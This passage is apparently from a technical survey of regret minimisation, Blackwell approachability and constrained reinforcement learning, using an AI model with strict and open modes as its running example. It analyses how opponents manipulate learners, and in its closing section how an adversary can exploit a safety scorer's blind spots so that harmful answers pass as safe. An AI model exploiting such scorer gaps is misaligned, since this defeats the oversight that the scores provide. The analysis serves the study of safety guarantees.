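The learner in Deng and colleagues' game has no ordinary regret, but it has a swap regret of 450, because replacing every Right with Mid would have earned it 450 more. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value from a learner with no swap regret.

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\lambda_a$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $a$, $y_a$ the opponent's mix of actions in those rounds, $u_O$ the opponent's payoff and $V$ its Stackelberg value. If the learner has no swap regret, $a$ must be a best reply to $y_a$, apart from an error that vanishes over time. The opponent could therefore have earned $u_O(a,y_a)$ by committing to $y_a$ from the start. Its average payoff is

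$$\sum_a\lambda_a\,u_O(a,y_a)\;\le\;\max_a u_O(a,y_a)\;\le\;V,$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. An algorithm is non-manipulable if an opponent gains nothing by varying its play over time, whatever the opponent's payoffs are.

With only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret. The learner can replace its first action with its second, replace its second with its first, or do both, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains. An assistant that chooses between strict and open mode with no regret on its score is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation. A third mode, such as referring requests to a person, could make it vulnerable. Deng and colleagues also show that no regret is enough to prevent the manipulation in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

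*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) expresses these ideas with menus. An average outcome lists how often each pair of actions occurred. In the attack above, it was Top and Left in 50 per cent of rounds, Bottom and Left in 5 per cent, and Bottom and Right in 45 per cent. A learning algorithm's menu contains every average outcome that an opponent can bring about in the long run, and all weighted averages of these outcomes. The opponent in effect picks the outcome it likes best from the menu.

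By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex set of outcomes is the menu of some algorithm exactly when, for every mix of the opponent's actions, the learner has a reply that gives an outcome in the set. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this to prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. This menu contains only weighted averages of outcomes in which the learner plays a best reply to a fixed mix of the opponent's actions. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm includes all of these and may include more, such as the outcome in which the opponent earned 0.9 per round.

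The extra outcomes can make an algorithm worse for the learner. In some games, exponential weights is Pareto-dominated, meaning another algorithm does at least as well whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and much better for some payoffs. No-swap-regret algorithms are never Pareto-dominated. But infinitely many other algorithms are also undominated, so the 2024 paper does not conclude that learners should always use a no-swap-regret algorithm. It also cites work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

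A learner that knows something about its opponent may therefore want a larger menu. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) considers a learner that knows the possible types of opponent, their payoffs and their probabilities. It shows how to find the best no-regret algorithm for this learner in polynomial time. The algorithm in effect offers each type of opponent a chosen outcome, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from it. The problem seems much harder without the no-regret requirement.

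### How a learner keeps swap regret low

A standard method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for Right, for example, learns what to play in place of Right. Each round has three steps:

1. Every copy proposes a mixed action. The proposals form the rows of a table $Q$.
2. The learner plays a mixed action $x$ with $x=xQ$, which means that replacing every action with its copy's proposal leaves $x$ unchanged.
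3. Each copy learns from the result in proportion to the probability that $x$ gave to its action.

In Deng and colleagues' game, the learner starts playing Right only after the opponent has switched to Bottom. The copy for Right therefore learns mostly from rounds where the opponent plays Bottom, and it soon proposes Mid.

This is practical for a short list of actions. In larger problems, the learner picks a point from a convex set in $d$ dimensions, such as a complete strategy for a card game, and keeping full swap regret low becomes intractable. Linear swap regret is a weaker measure that only considers replacement rules given by a linear formula plus a constant. Profile swap regret measures how far the average outcome is from a weighted average of best replies. A learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no profile swap regret.

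The algorithm in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* controls both, with linear swap regret of order $d\sqrt T$. The only earlier efficient algorithm for general convex sets had a bound of order $d^4\sqrt T$ or worse, at least 1,000 times as large for $d=10$, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that, over enough rounds, no algorithm can beat order $d\sqrt T$ on every convex set. However, the new algorithm has to rescale the set before play begins, which may be slow.

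### Several learners facing one opponent

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) studies several learners who face the same opponent. Its example is an online marketplace where sellers set prices by algorithm and the owner wants as much of their profit as possible. The learners are jointly non-manipulable if, whatever the opponent's payoffs are, it does no better in the long run by varying its play than by repeating one mixed action. They could achieve this by acting as a single learner with shared private random draws, but competing sellers may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

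If the learners draw their actions independently, it is not enough for each of them to have no swap regret. Suppose two learners and an opponent each pick 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for matching the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 when the learners disagree. Both learners run Blum and Mansour's method.

If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, the counts of the two numbers never differ by more than one. Both learners then pick each number with probability close to one half, so they disagree in about half of the rounds. If the opponent instead draws from a fixed mix, one count usually gets well ahead of the other by chance. Both learners see the same history, so both become more likely to pick the number that is ahead, and they disagree less often. If each picks it with probability 0.7, they disagree in only 42 per cent of rounds.

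The opponent therefore earns more by alternating than by repeating any mixed action. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, but it does not vanish as the game gets longer.

They also construct algorithms that together are non-manipulable and give each learner no swap regret. The target is the set of weighted averages of outcomes in which the opponent plays a fixed mix and the learners reply with a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no learner could gain by changing its own mixed action alone. The learners' algorithms all do the same calculation in each round:

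1. They add up the differences so far between the actual outcomes and a list of outcomes in the target.
2. They imagine an opponent whose payoff is highest where these differences are largest, and compute a Nash equilibrium of the game between it and the learners.
3. Each learner plays its part of the equilibrium, and the equilibrium becomes the next outcome on the list.

The real opponent can't increase the accumulated difference by more than the imagined one would, so the Pythagorean argument from Blackwell's theorem applies. After $T$ rounds, the average outcome is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the target, or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. The target consists of weighted averages of Nash equilibrium outcomes, and a further construction ensures that the opponent can obtain each of these outcomes in the long run by repeating a fixed mix. No weighted average gives the opponent a higher payoff than the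 best of these outcomes, so the opponent gains nothing by varying its play. In another version, a learner switches to Blum and Mansour's method if it detects that others have abandoned the scheme, so it still has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the main algorithm, including its key insights.

Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that there is probably no fast alternative. Their proof starts with any two-player game, played by two learners, and adds an opponent with one action for each way a learner could deviate. The opponent's payoff from an action is whatever the learner would gain from that deviation. The opponent sees the learners' mixed actions before it moves, so it can gain in every round in which they are not at an equilibrium. But if the learners have no regret,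 an opponent that plays the same mixed action in every round gains nothing in the long run.

Jointly non-manipulable learners with no regret must therefore be close to an equilibrium in most rounds, so running their algorithms would find one. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

The same work extends Blackwell's theorem to independent learners. Together, they can approach a bounded closed convex target exactly when it satisfies the halfspace condition. The response condition no longer determines whether they can, because their independent mixed actions do not form a convex set, so the minimax argument fails.

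### When the opponent moves second

In all these results, the opponent may know the learner's mixed action but not the action the learner draws from it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, consider an opponent who sees the drawn action before moving. A target bounded by flat sides is then approachable exactly when

$$\text{for every halfspace } H\supseteq S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } r(a,b)\in H \text{ for every } b.$$

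Blackwell's halfspace condition requires only a suitable mixed action, but against this opponent the learner needs a single safe action, because the opponent can respond separately to each action the learner draws. The learner can still change actions as its record changes, but randomising no longer protects it.

The assistant with two modes fails this condition. If users can tell which mode it is in before they send a request, perhaps because the interface displays it, they can send benign requests in strict mode and hostile ones in open mode. Each round then gives surpluses of either (−1, 0.5) or (0.5, −3) in helpfulness and safety, so the two always add up to less than zero. The assistant gets closest to its floors by using open mode in about 22 per cent of rounds, which leaves average helpfulness 0.66 below its floor and average safety 0.28 below. No algorithm can reduce the resulting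 distance of 0.72 from the target, although both floors are approachable when users cannot see the mode. Referring requests to a person, with a surplus of 0.2 on both measurements, would make the floors approachable again, because that action is safe for every halfspace.

Deciding whether a target is approachable is still NP-hard in this version, even if the target consists only of floors. With a fixed number of measurements, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can decide this exactly in polynomial time when the opponent moves second. For simultaneous moves, their polynomial-time method gives only an approximate answer. The exact method checks up to $(mn)^{k+1}$ cases for $m$ actions, $n$ conditions and $k$ measurements. With ten actions and ten conditions, that is up to a million cases for two measurements and a trillion for five.

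The problem is much easier if the learner moves second, because it then only has to check, for each condition separately, that some mixture of its actions gives a payoff in the target. If the assistant could identify each request as benign or hostile before choosing its mode, the developer could raise both floors by 0.5, compared with about 0.07 when the assistant has to choose first without showing its mode.

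## Agents whose actions change the situation they face

In all the games so far, the learner has the same actions and the same possible payoffs in every round, whatever it did before. An open answer from the assistant with two modes may attract more hostile traffic, but it does not change the payoff table. Many agents, however, do change what they can achieve later. A robot that drives into a ditch may not get out, and a coding agent that deletes a database cannot use it to answer later questions.

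Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the results of their actions, models these problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent observes the current state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. Each step usually also gives a single reward, but in a vector-valued process it gives a list of measurements, one for each requirement.

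A developer could still apply Blackwell's theorem to single steps by treating the state as something the adversary chooses, but the test would be much too strict. In the patrolling problem, an adversary that chose the agent's location could keep it away from both monitored regions forever, so the response condition would fail even though the agent actually chooses its own moves and can meet both requirements. Looking at single steps can also be too optimistic, because an action with a good payoff now may lead to a state in which every later payoff is bad.

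The usual remedy is to treat a whole episode as one round. An episode begins in a starting state and ends after a limited number of steps, and then the process restarts. In each round the learner chooses a policy, which assigns a mixed action to every state, and the payoff vector contains the total measurements for the episode. This restores the setting of Blackwell's theorem, but the learner has far more choices. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, deterministic policies alone. The learner therefore needs an efficient way to find a good policy for given weights.

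### ApproPO

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, leave this search to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Their method, ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization), judges a policy $\pi$ by its long-term measurements

$$\bar z(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\ge0}\gamma^i z_i\;\Big|\;\pi\Big],$$

where $z_i$ is the measurement vector at step $i$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a measurement 100 steps ahead counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and the weights of all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$.

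The goal is to find a mixed policy whose long-term measurements are in the target set. A mixed policy is a probability distribution over several trained policies. The agent draws one at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

For a target that is a cone, such as a set of floors at zero, each round of ApproPO has four steps:

1. Online gradient descent picks a weight vector $w_t$ of length at most 1.
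2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy $\pi_t$ on the single reward $w_t\cdot z$. An algorithm in this role is a best-response oracle. Its policy may fall short of the best possible weighted total by up to $\varepsilon_0$.
3. The agent runs $\pi_t$ for several episodes and averages the results. This gives an estimate $\hat z_t$ that is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the policy's true long-term measurements.
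4. Gradient descent moves the weights to $w_t-\eta\hat z_t$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then to the nearest permitted weight vector. This puts more weight on requirements that $\pi_t$ missed.

After $T$ rounds, ApproPO returns the mixed policy $\bar\mu$ that gives each of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ the same chance.

The weights follow the same rule as in the reduction from approachability to regret minimisation, but step 2 is easier. In Blackwell's game, the learner needs a mixed action that is safe against every condition. ApproPO has no adversary, so it only needs a policy with a non-negative weighted total. Such a policy exists if some mixed policy meets every requirement. The mixed policy's weighted total is then non-negative for all permitted weights, so for any given weights, at least one of the policies it mixes must also have a non-negative total.

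If no single step's measurement vector is longer than $B$, Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that

$$d\big(\bar z(\bar\mu),C\big)\;\le\;\min_\mu d\big(\bar z(\mu),C\big)+\frac{\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt T}+\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1.$$

The first term on the right is the smallest distance from the target $C$ that any mixed policy can achieve, which is zero if the requirements are compatible. The proof assumes that any two permitted weight vectors are at most 1 apart, but with two floors they can be $\sqrt2$ apart. The bound still holds if the weights start at zero.

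Suppose $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Long-term measurement vectors can then have length up to 100, and the term that shrinks is about $100/\sqrt T$. Reducing it to 1, or 1 per cent of that maximum length, takes about 10,000 rounds, each with its own trained policy. More rounds do not reduce $\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1$. If every policy falls 2 short of the best total and every estimate is off by 0.5, the guaranteed distance never drops below 3.

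Targets that are not cones again need an extra coordinate. If the longest vector in the target has length 100, the published bound requires more than 200 million policies for the same accuracy. This is needlessly high because the bound counts the extra coordinate at full size in every step, while the construction uses only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of that size. Correcting for this lowers the number to about 45,000.

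ApproPO spends most of its time training policies, but it can avoid much of this training. If the developer only wants to meet the requirements, training can stop as soon as a policy's weighted total is roughly zero or higher. The program also stores every trained policy with its estimated measurements. When the weights change, it recalculates the stored policies' weighted totals and reuses a policy whose total is high enough. If no stored policy qualifies, it continues training from the best one.

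An estimated weighted total below $-(\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1)$ proves that no mixed policy meets the requirements, provided the two error limits hold. In practice, the program labels a problem "empirically infeasible" when training takes too long. That could also happen when a good policy exists but the training algorithm failed to find it.

### The rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid where a simulated Mars rover drives from one corner to the opposite one. In 5 per cent of steps, a random action replaces the one the rover chose. An episode ends when the rover reaches the goal, hits a rock or has taken 300 steps. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the total reward, which falls a little with every step, had to be at least −0.17.

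A second version added a diversity constraint to make the rover explore. It required the rover's visiting frequencies to be within a distance of 0.12 from the uniform distribution over the rock-free cells in the upper-right half of the grid.

The experiments compared ApproPO with reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), a 2019 method by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor that adjusts the weights while a single policy trains. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the safety limit on average and earned about as much reward as RCPO after a similar number of environment steps, around 8,000. With the diversity constraint, ApproPO also spread its visits more evenly. RCPO cannot enforce this constraint because it only handles separate limits on individual measurements.

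The reward floor of −0.17 was slightly below the reward RCPO had reached, so the ApproPO experiment started with a good estimate of what was attainable. Without one, a developer would have to solve a series of problems to find the highest attainable floor.

The rover needed fewer steps in total than the 10,000 trained policies in the example above. One reason is that an episode contains at most one collision, so the collision total is at most 1, not 100. Reusing stored policies also reduces the training needed.

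The rover's environment follows fixed probabilities, so the guarantee would not cover an adversary that moved the rocks. It also covers only the finished mixed policy, not collisions during training, and that policy meets the limits only on average over the lottery. If half of the policies in the lottery hit a rock with probability 0.4 and the rest never do, the mixed policy meets the limit of 0.2 exactly, but in half of all episodes the rover follows a policy that exceeds it.

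### Adding an opponent

*Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) reintroduces the adversary. In its vector-valued Markov game, the learner and the adversary both act at each step, and both actions affect the next state and the measurements. Every episode starts in the same state and lasts $H$ steps. The goal is for the learner's total measurements per episode, averaged over $K$ episodes, to approach a convex target set.

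The response condition carries over with policies in place of actions. For every policy the opponent might use, the learner must have a policy whose expected totals are in the target, and this is again equivalent to the halfspace condition. The new difficulty is that the learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to explore. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It chooses weights by projecting its average totals onto the target, or with a no-regret algorithm.
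2. It estimates the transition probabilities from its records and computes the policy with the best worst-case weighted total. The calculation gives a bonus to combinations of states and actions that it has rarely seen, which encourages it to try them.
3. It plays this policy and records the opponent's actions and the states that follow.

With $d$ measurements, $S$ states, $A$ actions for the learner and $B$ for the opponent, the distance from an approachable target is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

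$$\sqrt{\frac{\min\{d,S\}\,d\,H^4SAB}{K}}.$$

With two measurements, 20 states, four actions on each side and ten steps, the learner needs about 13 million episodes to guarantee a distance of at most 1 from the target, ignoring constants. This guarantee is still coarse, because each measurement's total can range from 0 to 10. If the target is not approachable, the learner ends up at most $\delta$ further away, where $\delta$ is how far the developer would have to expand the target to make it approachable. As with Blackwell's algorithm, the learner does not need to know $\delta$.

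Another version, for settings without an opponent, also minimises a cost while approaching the target. Its bound on the extra cost contains the factor $2/\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the smallest angle at which the boundary of the target meets the boundary of what the agent can achieve. The factor is 2 for a right angle and about 115 for an angle of one degree. When the boundaries are almost parallel, breaching the requirements slightly can lower the cost a lot, so an algorithm that tolerates slight breaches may end up far from the best policy that meets the requirements.

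### Exploring before setting the weights

ApproPO may have to train again whenever the weights change, even though the environment stays the same. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) avoids this by having the agent first explore without any reward, seeking out the states and actions whose results it is least certain about. This gives the agent a model accurate enough to plan for any weights. It then updates the weights as before, but computes each new policy from the model and runs it for only one real episode.

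Exploration takes up nearly all the episodes. Suppose again that there are two measurements, 20 states, four actions and ten steps, and that the agent must come within 0.1 of the best achievable distance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are about 176 million episodes for exploration and 10,000 for the weight updates.

The method also works with infinitely many states if a known list of features describes every state and action, and the transition probabilities and measurements are linear in those features. With 10 features, the same calculation gives a bound of 100 billion episodes, however many states there are. This improves on the bound for finite tables only when there are more than about 1,500 states. Against an opponent, the result covers only finite tables and requires a preliminary phase of self-play. Because the agent ignores all requirements while it explores,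 the method is best suited to simulators and other settings where mistakes cause no lasting damage.

### Doing without episodes

Some agents run continuously, such as a heating controller that nobody resets at the end of the day. Approachability can still work for them if a particular state keeps recurring, because the learner can treat the time between two visits to that state as one round. Nahum Shimkin and Shie Mannor used this idea to extend Blackwell's theorem to games with several states. One resulting method ran a separate learning algorithm in parallel for each possible direction of the weights.

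The method in *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (Misra, Bujorianu and Wisniewski, 2025) needs only one. Each time the agent returns to the chosen state, it projects its average measurements onto the target and updates the weights. Between visits, it uses policy gradient to adjust its policy's parameters in small steps toward a higher reward under the current weights. The policy can be a parametric function, so the state space may be continuous.

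They assume that the process is ergodic whatever policies the two players use, so the share of time spent in each state settles at a fixed value regardless of where the process began. The average time between visits to a state is the inverse of this share. If the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in the chosen state, it updates the weights about every 100 steps.

The convergence proof is only a sketch, and it assumes without proof that by the next visit the policy will achieve at least the best worst-case score for the current weights. Gradient steps may improve the policy without reaching that score, especially if there are only 100 of them. Misra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated house where the controller must keep temperature and humidity comfortable while an adversary picks the worst available outcomes. The long-run average reached the target, but there is no bound on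 how long this takes in general.

Recurrence assumptions are common. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) makes a related one for ordinary single-reward problems, which it solves by running regret matching separately in every state. Emanuel Milman removed the recurrence assumption for approachability in 2006, but Misra and colleagues note that his policy is hard to compute and depends on constants the learner must know.

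### Constraints that change between episodes

An adversary can also control the constraints. A learner may then be unable to match the best reward in hindsight, even without states, as in the two-by-two game from 2009. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, study the same problem in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, while an adversary chooses new rewards and constraint costs for every episode.

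The algorithm estimates the cost of each action in each state and only considers policies that look acceptable under these estimates. While total violation is low, it uses the plain average of past costs. Once violation passes a threshold, it gives more weight to recent costs, so the set of acceptable policies follows the changing constraints more quickly.

Signed violation is of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, and the agent earns at least a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the highest reward possible without constraints, minus a term of order $\sqrt T$. Here $\rho$ is a margin by which some policy satisfies every constraint in every episode, wherever it goes. The fraction comes from a simple mixture. Suppose costs are at most 1 per step, and an agent follows the most rewarding policy with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the safe one otherwise. Its expected cost is then at most

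$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot1+\frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot(-\rho)=0.$$

If $\rho$ is zero, the violation bound still holds but the reward guarantee is empty.

The constants in the explicit bound are so large that, for two constraints, 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the bound on average violation is still 7.9 per episode after a billion episodes, when the largest possible value is 10. The algorithm did much better than this bound in simulations with random constraints, and its violation was well below that of two earlier methods. With random constraints, it also has a $\sqrt T$ bound in which safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, although slack and breaches can still cancel within an episode.

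The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What an adversary controls | States | How the agent starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miryoosefi and colleagues | Nothing | Any the training algorithm can handle | New episode |
| Yu and colleagues | An opponent's actions | Finite table | New episode |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, no opponent | Nothing | Finite table or linear features | New episode |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, with opponent | An opponent's actions | Finite table | New episode |
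| Misra and colleagues | An opponent's actions | Finite or continuous, with a sketched proof | Recurring state |
| Stradi and colleagues | Rewards and constraints | Finite table | New episode |

In all of these methods, the rules that determine the next state stay the same, but an opponent who changes policy between episodes changes the transition probabilities that the learner faces. Yu and colleagues considered comparing the learner with the best reply in hindsight to everything the opponent did. They rejected this benchmark as computationally infeasible, citing an exponential lower bound from 2020 by Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu that applies even with a single reward. In games without states, ordinary no-regret algorithms compete with the best fixed action in hindsight using little computation. With states, an efficient learner may have to settle for what it could have guaranteed against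 the worst opponent, even if the actual opponent was much milder.

### Harm that later rounds cannot repair

An average can recover from a bad stretch only if the stretch ends. Suppose an agent has an average safety surplus of 0.5 after 10,000 steps and then enters a state it cannot leave, where every step falls 1 below the floor. Its average stays above the floor for another 5,000 steps, then keeps falling towards −1 whatever the agent does.

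For some kinds of harm, even one occurrence is too many. An agent that risks a fatal error with probability 0.001 per round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, and practically no chance of getting through a million. Yet most of the guarantees so far would allow this error rate over $T$ = 1,000,000 rounds, because the expected number of errors is 1,000, which is only $\sqrt T$.

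In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the sum of payoffs with a product. The payoff $\mu_t$ in round $t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round is then $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$, and one payoff of zero makes the product zero.

Trial and error cannot solve this problem, because an agent with no other information cannot tell an untried action that leads to lasting success from one that leads to disaster. The agent can instead ask a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do in the current situation, much as the assistant could refer a request to a person. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. As runs get longer, both this total regret and the share of rounds in which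 the agent asks for help should approach zero.

The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer again, it needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

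For example, if $L=0.1$ and two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent also has to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has finite Littlestone dimension, which means an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on a learner who predicts the mentor's actions. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of questions both approach zero.

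Even simple classes can fail this test. Suppose the mentor stops a transaction whenever its risk score is above some cut-off between 0 and 1. An adversary can keep choosing scores in the middle of the range where the cut-off might be, so there is no limit to the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues cover this case by requiring instead that the class have finite VC dimension, another measure of complexity, and that the adversary choose only a distribution of situations, which can't be too concentrated in any small region. As the agent narrows down the cut-off, fewer scores fall in the uncertain range.

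*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also seek reward. It allows infinitely many states, including some the agent cannot leave, and never resets the agent. Regret compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path, so an agent that ruins its situation early has high regret. Many earlier definitions compare actions only in the states the agent reaches, so an agent stuck where all actions are equally bad appears to make no further mistakes.

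The agent mostly follows an algorithm that would work well if every error could be repaired, but it asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in all problems of the 2024 kind also earns high reward in these decision processes without modification.

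The agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, so it is unsafe if the mentor is careless. It also has a single reward and no target set, so how to combine this protection with separate floors on several averages remains an open question. Two mentor results from 2019, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assumed finitely many states so that the agent could eventually ask its mentor about every one. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

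Learning is slow when states have many dimensions. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the regret bound of Plaut and colleagues grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, an agent with two-dimensional states needs a million steps to bring its regret down to 0.1 per step, while one with ten-dimensional states needs $10^{22}$.

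## Where the guarantees fail under function approximation

Agents that work with text, images or many sensor readings meet too many situations to store a separate entry for each. They use function approximation, which replaces exact tables of values, policies or scores with a parametric model such as a neural network. Blackwell's theorem still applies if its premises hold, but a trained model may fail to find the safe action, estimate the payoffs incorrectly or be compared with rules that no algorithm can learn. Developers also tend to deploy a single network, although the theorem needs an average over many.

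### Responses that are only nearly safe

In the reduction from approachability to regret minimisation, the learner's action must have an expected weighted total $w_t\cdot r_t$ of at least zero under every condition. Suppose training only finds actions whose total can be as low as $-\varepsilon$. The same one-line proof then gives

$$d(\bar r_T,C)\;\le\;\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}+\varepsilon.$$

As in ApproPO's bound, more rounds do not reduce the error term. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 for the assistant with two modes, the bound is 0.15 after 1,850 rounds and still 0.06 after 185,000. The actual shortfall can also persist. If there is only one floor and the learner's action falls $\varepsilon$ short of it under some condition, an adversary can repeat that condition forever and keep the average $\varepsilon$ below the floor.

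A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can compensate by raising every floor by that amount, provided the raised target is still approachable. The assistant's floors can rise by about 0.07, enough to absorb an error of 0.05 but not 0.1. With neural networks, however, the developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$. Running a policy in a fixed environment at least gives an estimate of its weighted total, but against an adversary the test would have to cover every condition.

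Some hard problems do have algorithms with a proven error limit. For example, suppose each action places inspectors at junctions so that every road has an inspector on at least one end. Finding the smallest such set of junctions is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm always finds one at most twice as large. In *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, Dan Garber and Mhna Massalha ask what a learner can guarantee with an algorithm whose solutions have an objective value at most $\alpha$ times the minimum. Their payoffs are non-negative losses, so smaller is better.

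The learner cannot always approach the target, or even the target scaled up by $\alpha$. Suppose it picks a number between 1 and 2, and its two losses are that number and 1. If the target is (1, 1), the learner could reach it by picking 1. But an approximation algorithm with factor $\alpha = 2$ may return 2 every time, giving losses of (2, 1), which is neither the target nor the doubled target, (2, 2).

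Garber and Massalha also accept every outcome at least as good as some point of the scaled target, so they accept (2, 1) because it is no worse than (2, 2) on either measurement. They prove that this larger target is approachable at the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate. With a factor of 2, a developer who wanted an average loss of at most 0.1 can guarantee at most 0.2. If the learner can also only approximate the adversary's worst condition, the two factors multiply, so a second factor of 2 raises the bound to 0.4.

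The method computes two actions in each round. The first is an imaginary action whose loss is low enough to approach the scaled target, but which the learner may not be able to take. The second is a real action whose loss is no higher than the imaginary action's on any measurement. The average loss of the imaginary actions approaches the scaled target, so the average loss of the real actions is at least as good. Over $T$ rounds, the number of calls to the approximation algorithm grows like $T^2$, which is about a million calls for a thousand rounds, ignoring constants.

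The value of this guarantee depends on which level of safety the developer counts as zero loss. Suppose the assistant's safety loss is 1 minus its safety surplus, where 1 is the maximum surplus. The safety floor then corresponds to a loss limit of 1, and doubling that limit allows average safety to fall one point below the floor.

### Estimated regrets

Regret matching has a similar weakness if a network estimates the regrets. Researchers use such estimates in large games like poker, where a table of every regret would be too big. After its first ten requests, the assistant had a regret of 3 for strict mode and 1 for open mode, so it used strict mode with probability 0.75. If a network estimates the regrets at 3 and 2, the probability drops to 0.6. A hostile request then changes the true regrets by 0.8 and −1.2 in expectation. Weighted by the true regrets of 3 and 1, these changes add up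 to 1.2 instead of cancelling, so the adversary can push the regrets further from the target.

D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, calculate the cost of such errors. Let $e_t$ be the sum of the errors in the positive regrets before round $t$. With $K$ actions and rewards between 0 and $U$, the expected regret per round is at most

$$\frac1T\sqrt{TU^2(K-1)+4U\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t}.$$

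If the errors stay below a fixed size, this bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. But total regrets can grow with the number of rounds, and a network that predicts the average regret per round to within $\delta$ has an error of about $\delta t$ in the total after $t$ rounds. The bound then levels off at $\sqrt{2U\delta}$. With $U=1$, an error of 0.01 in the average gives a bound of about 0.14.

For exponential weights, the bound instead grows by $2U$ times the average error in the action probabilities. When $U = 1$, probabilities that are off by 0.01 in total add 0.02 per round. D'Orazio and colleagues conclude that which method tolerates errors better depends on how large the regrets become.

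### Scores that an adversary can fool

The projection algorithm needs measurements of the assistant's helpfulness and safety after each round. In a large system, a trained model would probably provide them. The algorithm then controls the average of the model's scores, which differs from the true average by the model's average error over the rounds that took place.

Suppose a scorer rates harmful answers correctly for 99 per cent of the hostile requests in a test set. For the other 1 per cent, it gives a harmful open answer a safety score of 0.5 instead of −3. Its average error on open answers to hostile requests is only 0.035, but an adversary that discovers the faulty 1 per cent can send only those requests. Every recorded payoff then meets both floors, so the projection algorithm permits any action. If the assistant stays in open mode, its recorded distance from the target is zero while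 its true average safety is 3 points below the safety floor.

More rounds will not correct this. To bound the damage, the developer needs to know the largest average error an adversary can sustain, which ordinary test accuracy does not measure.

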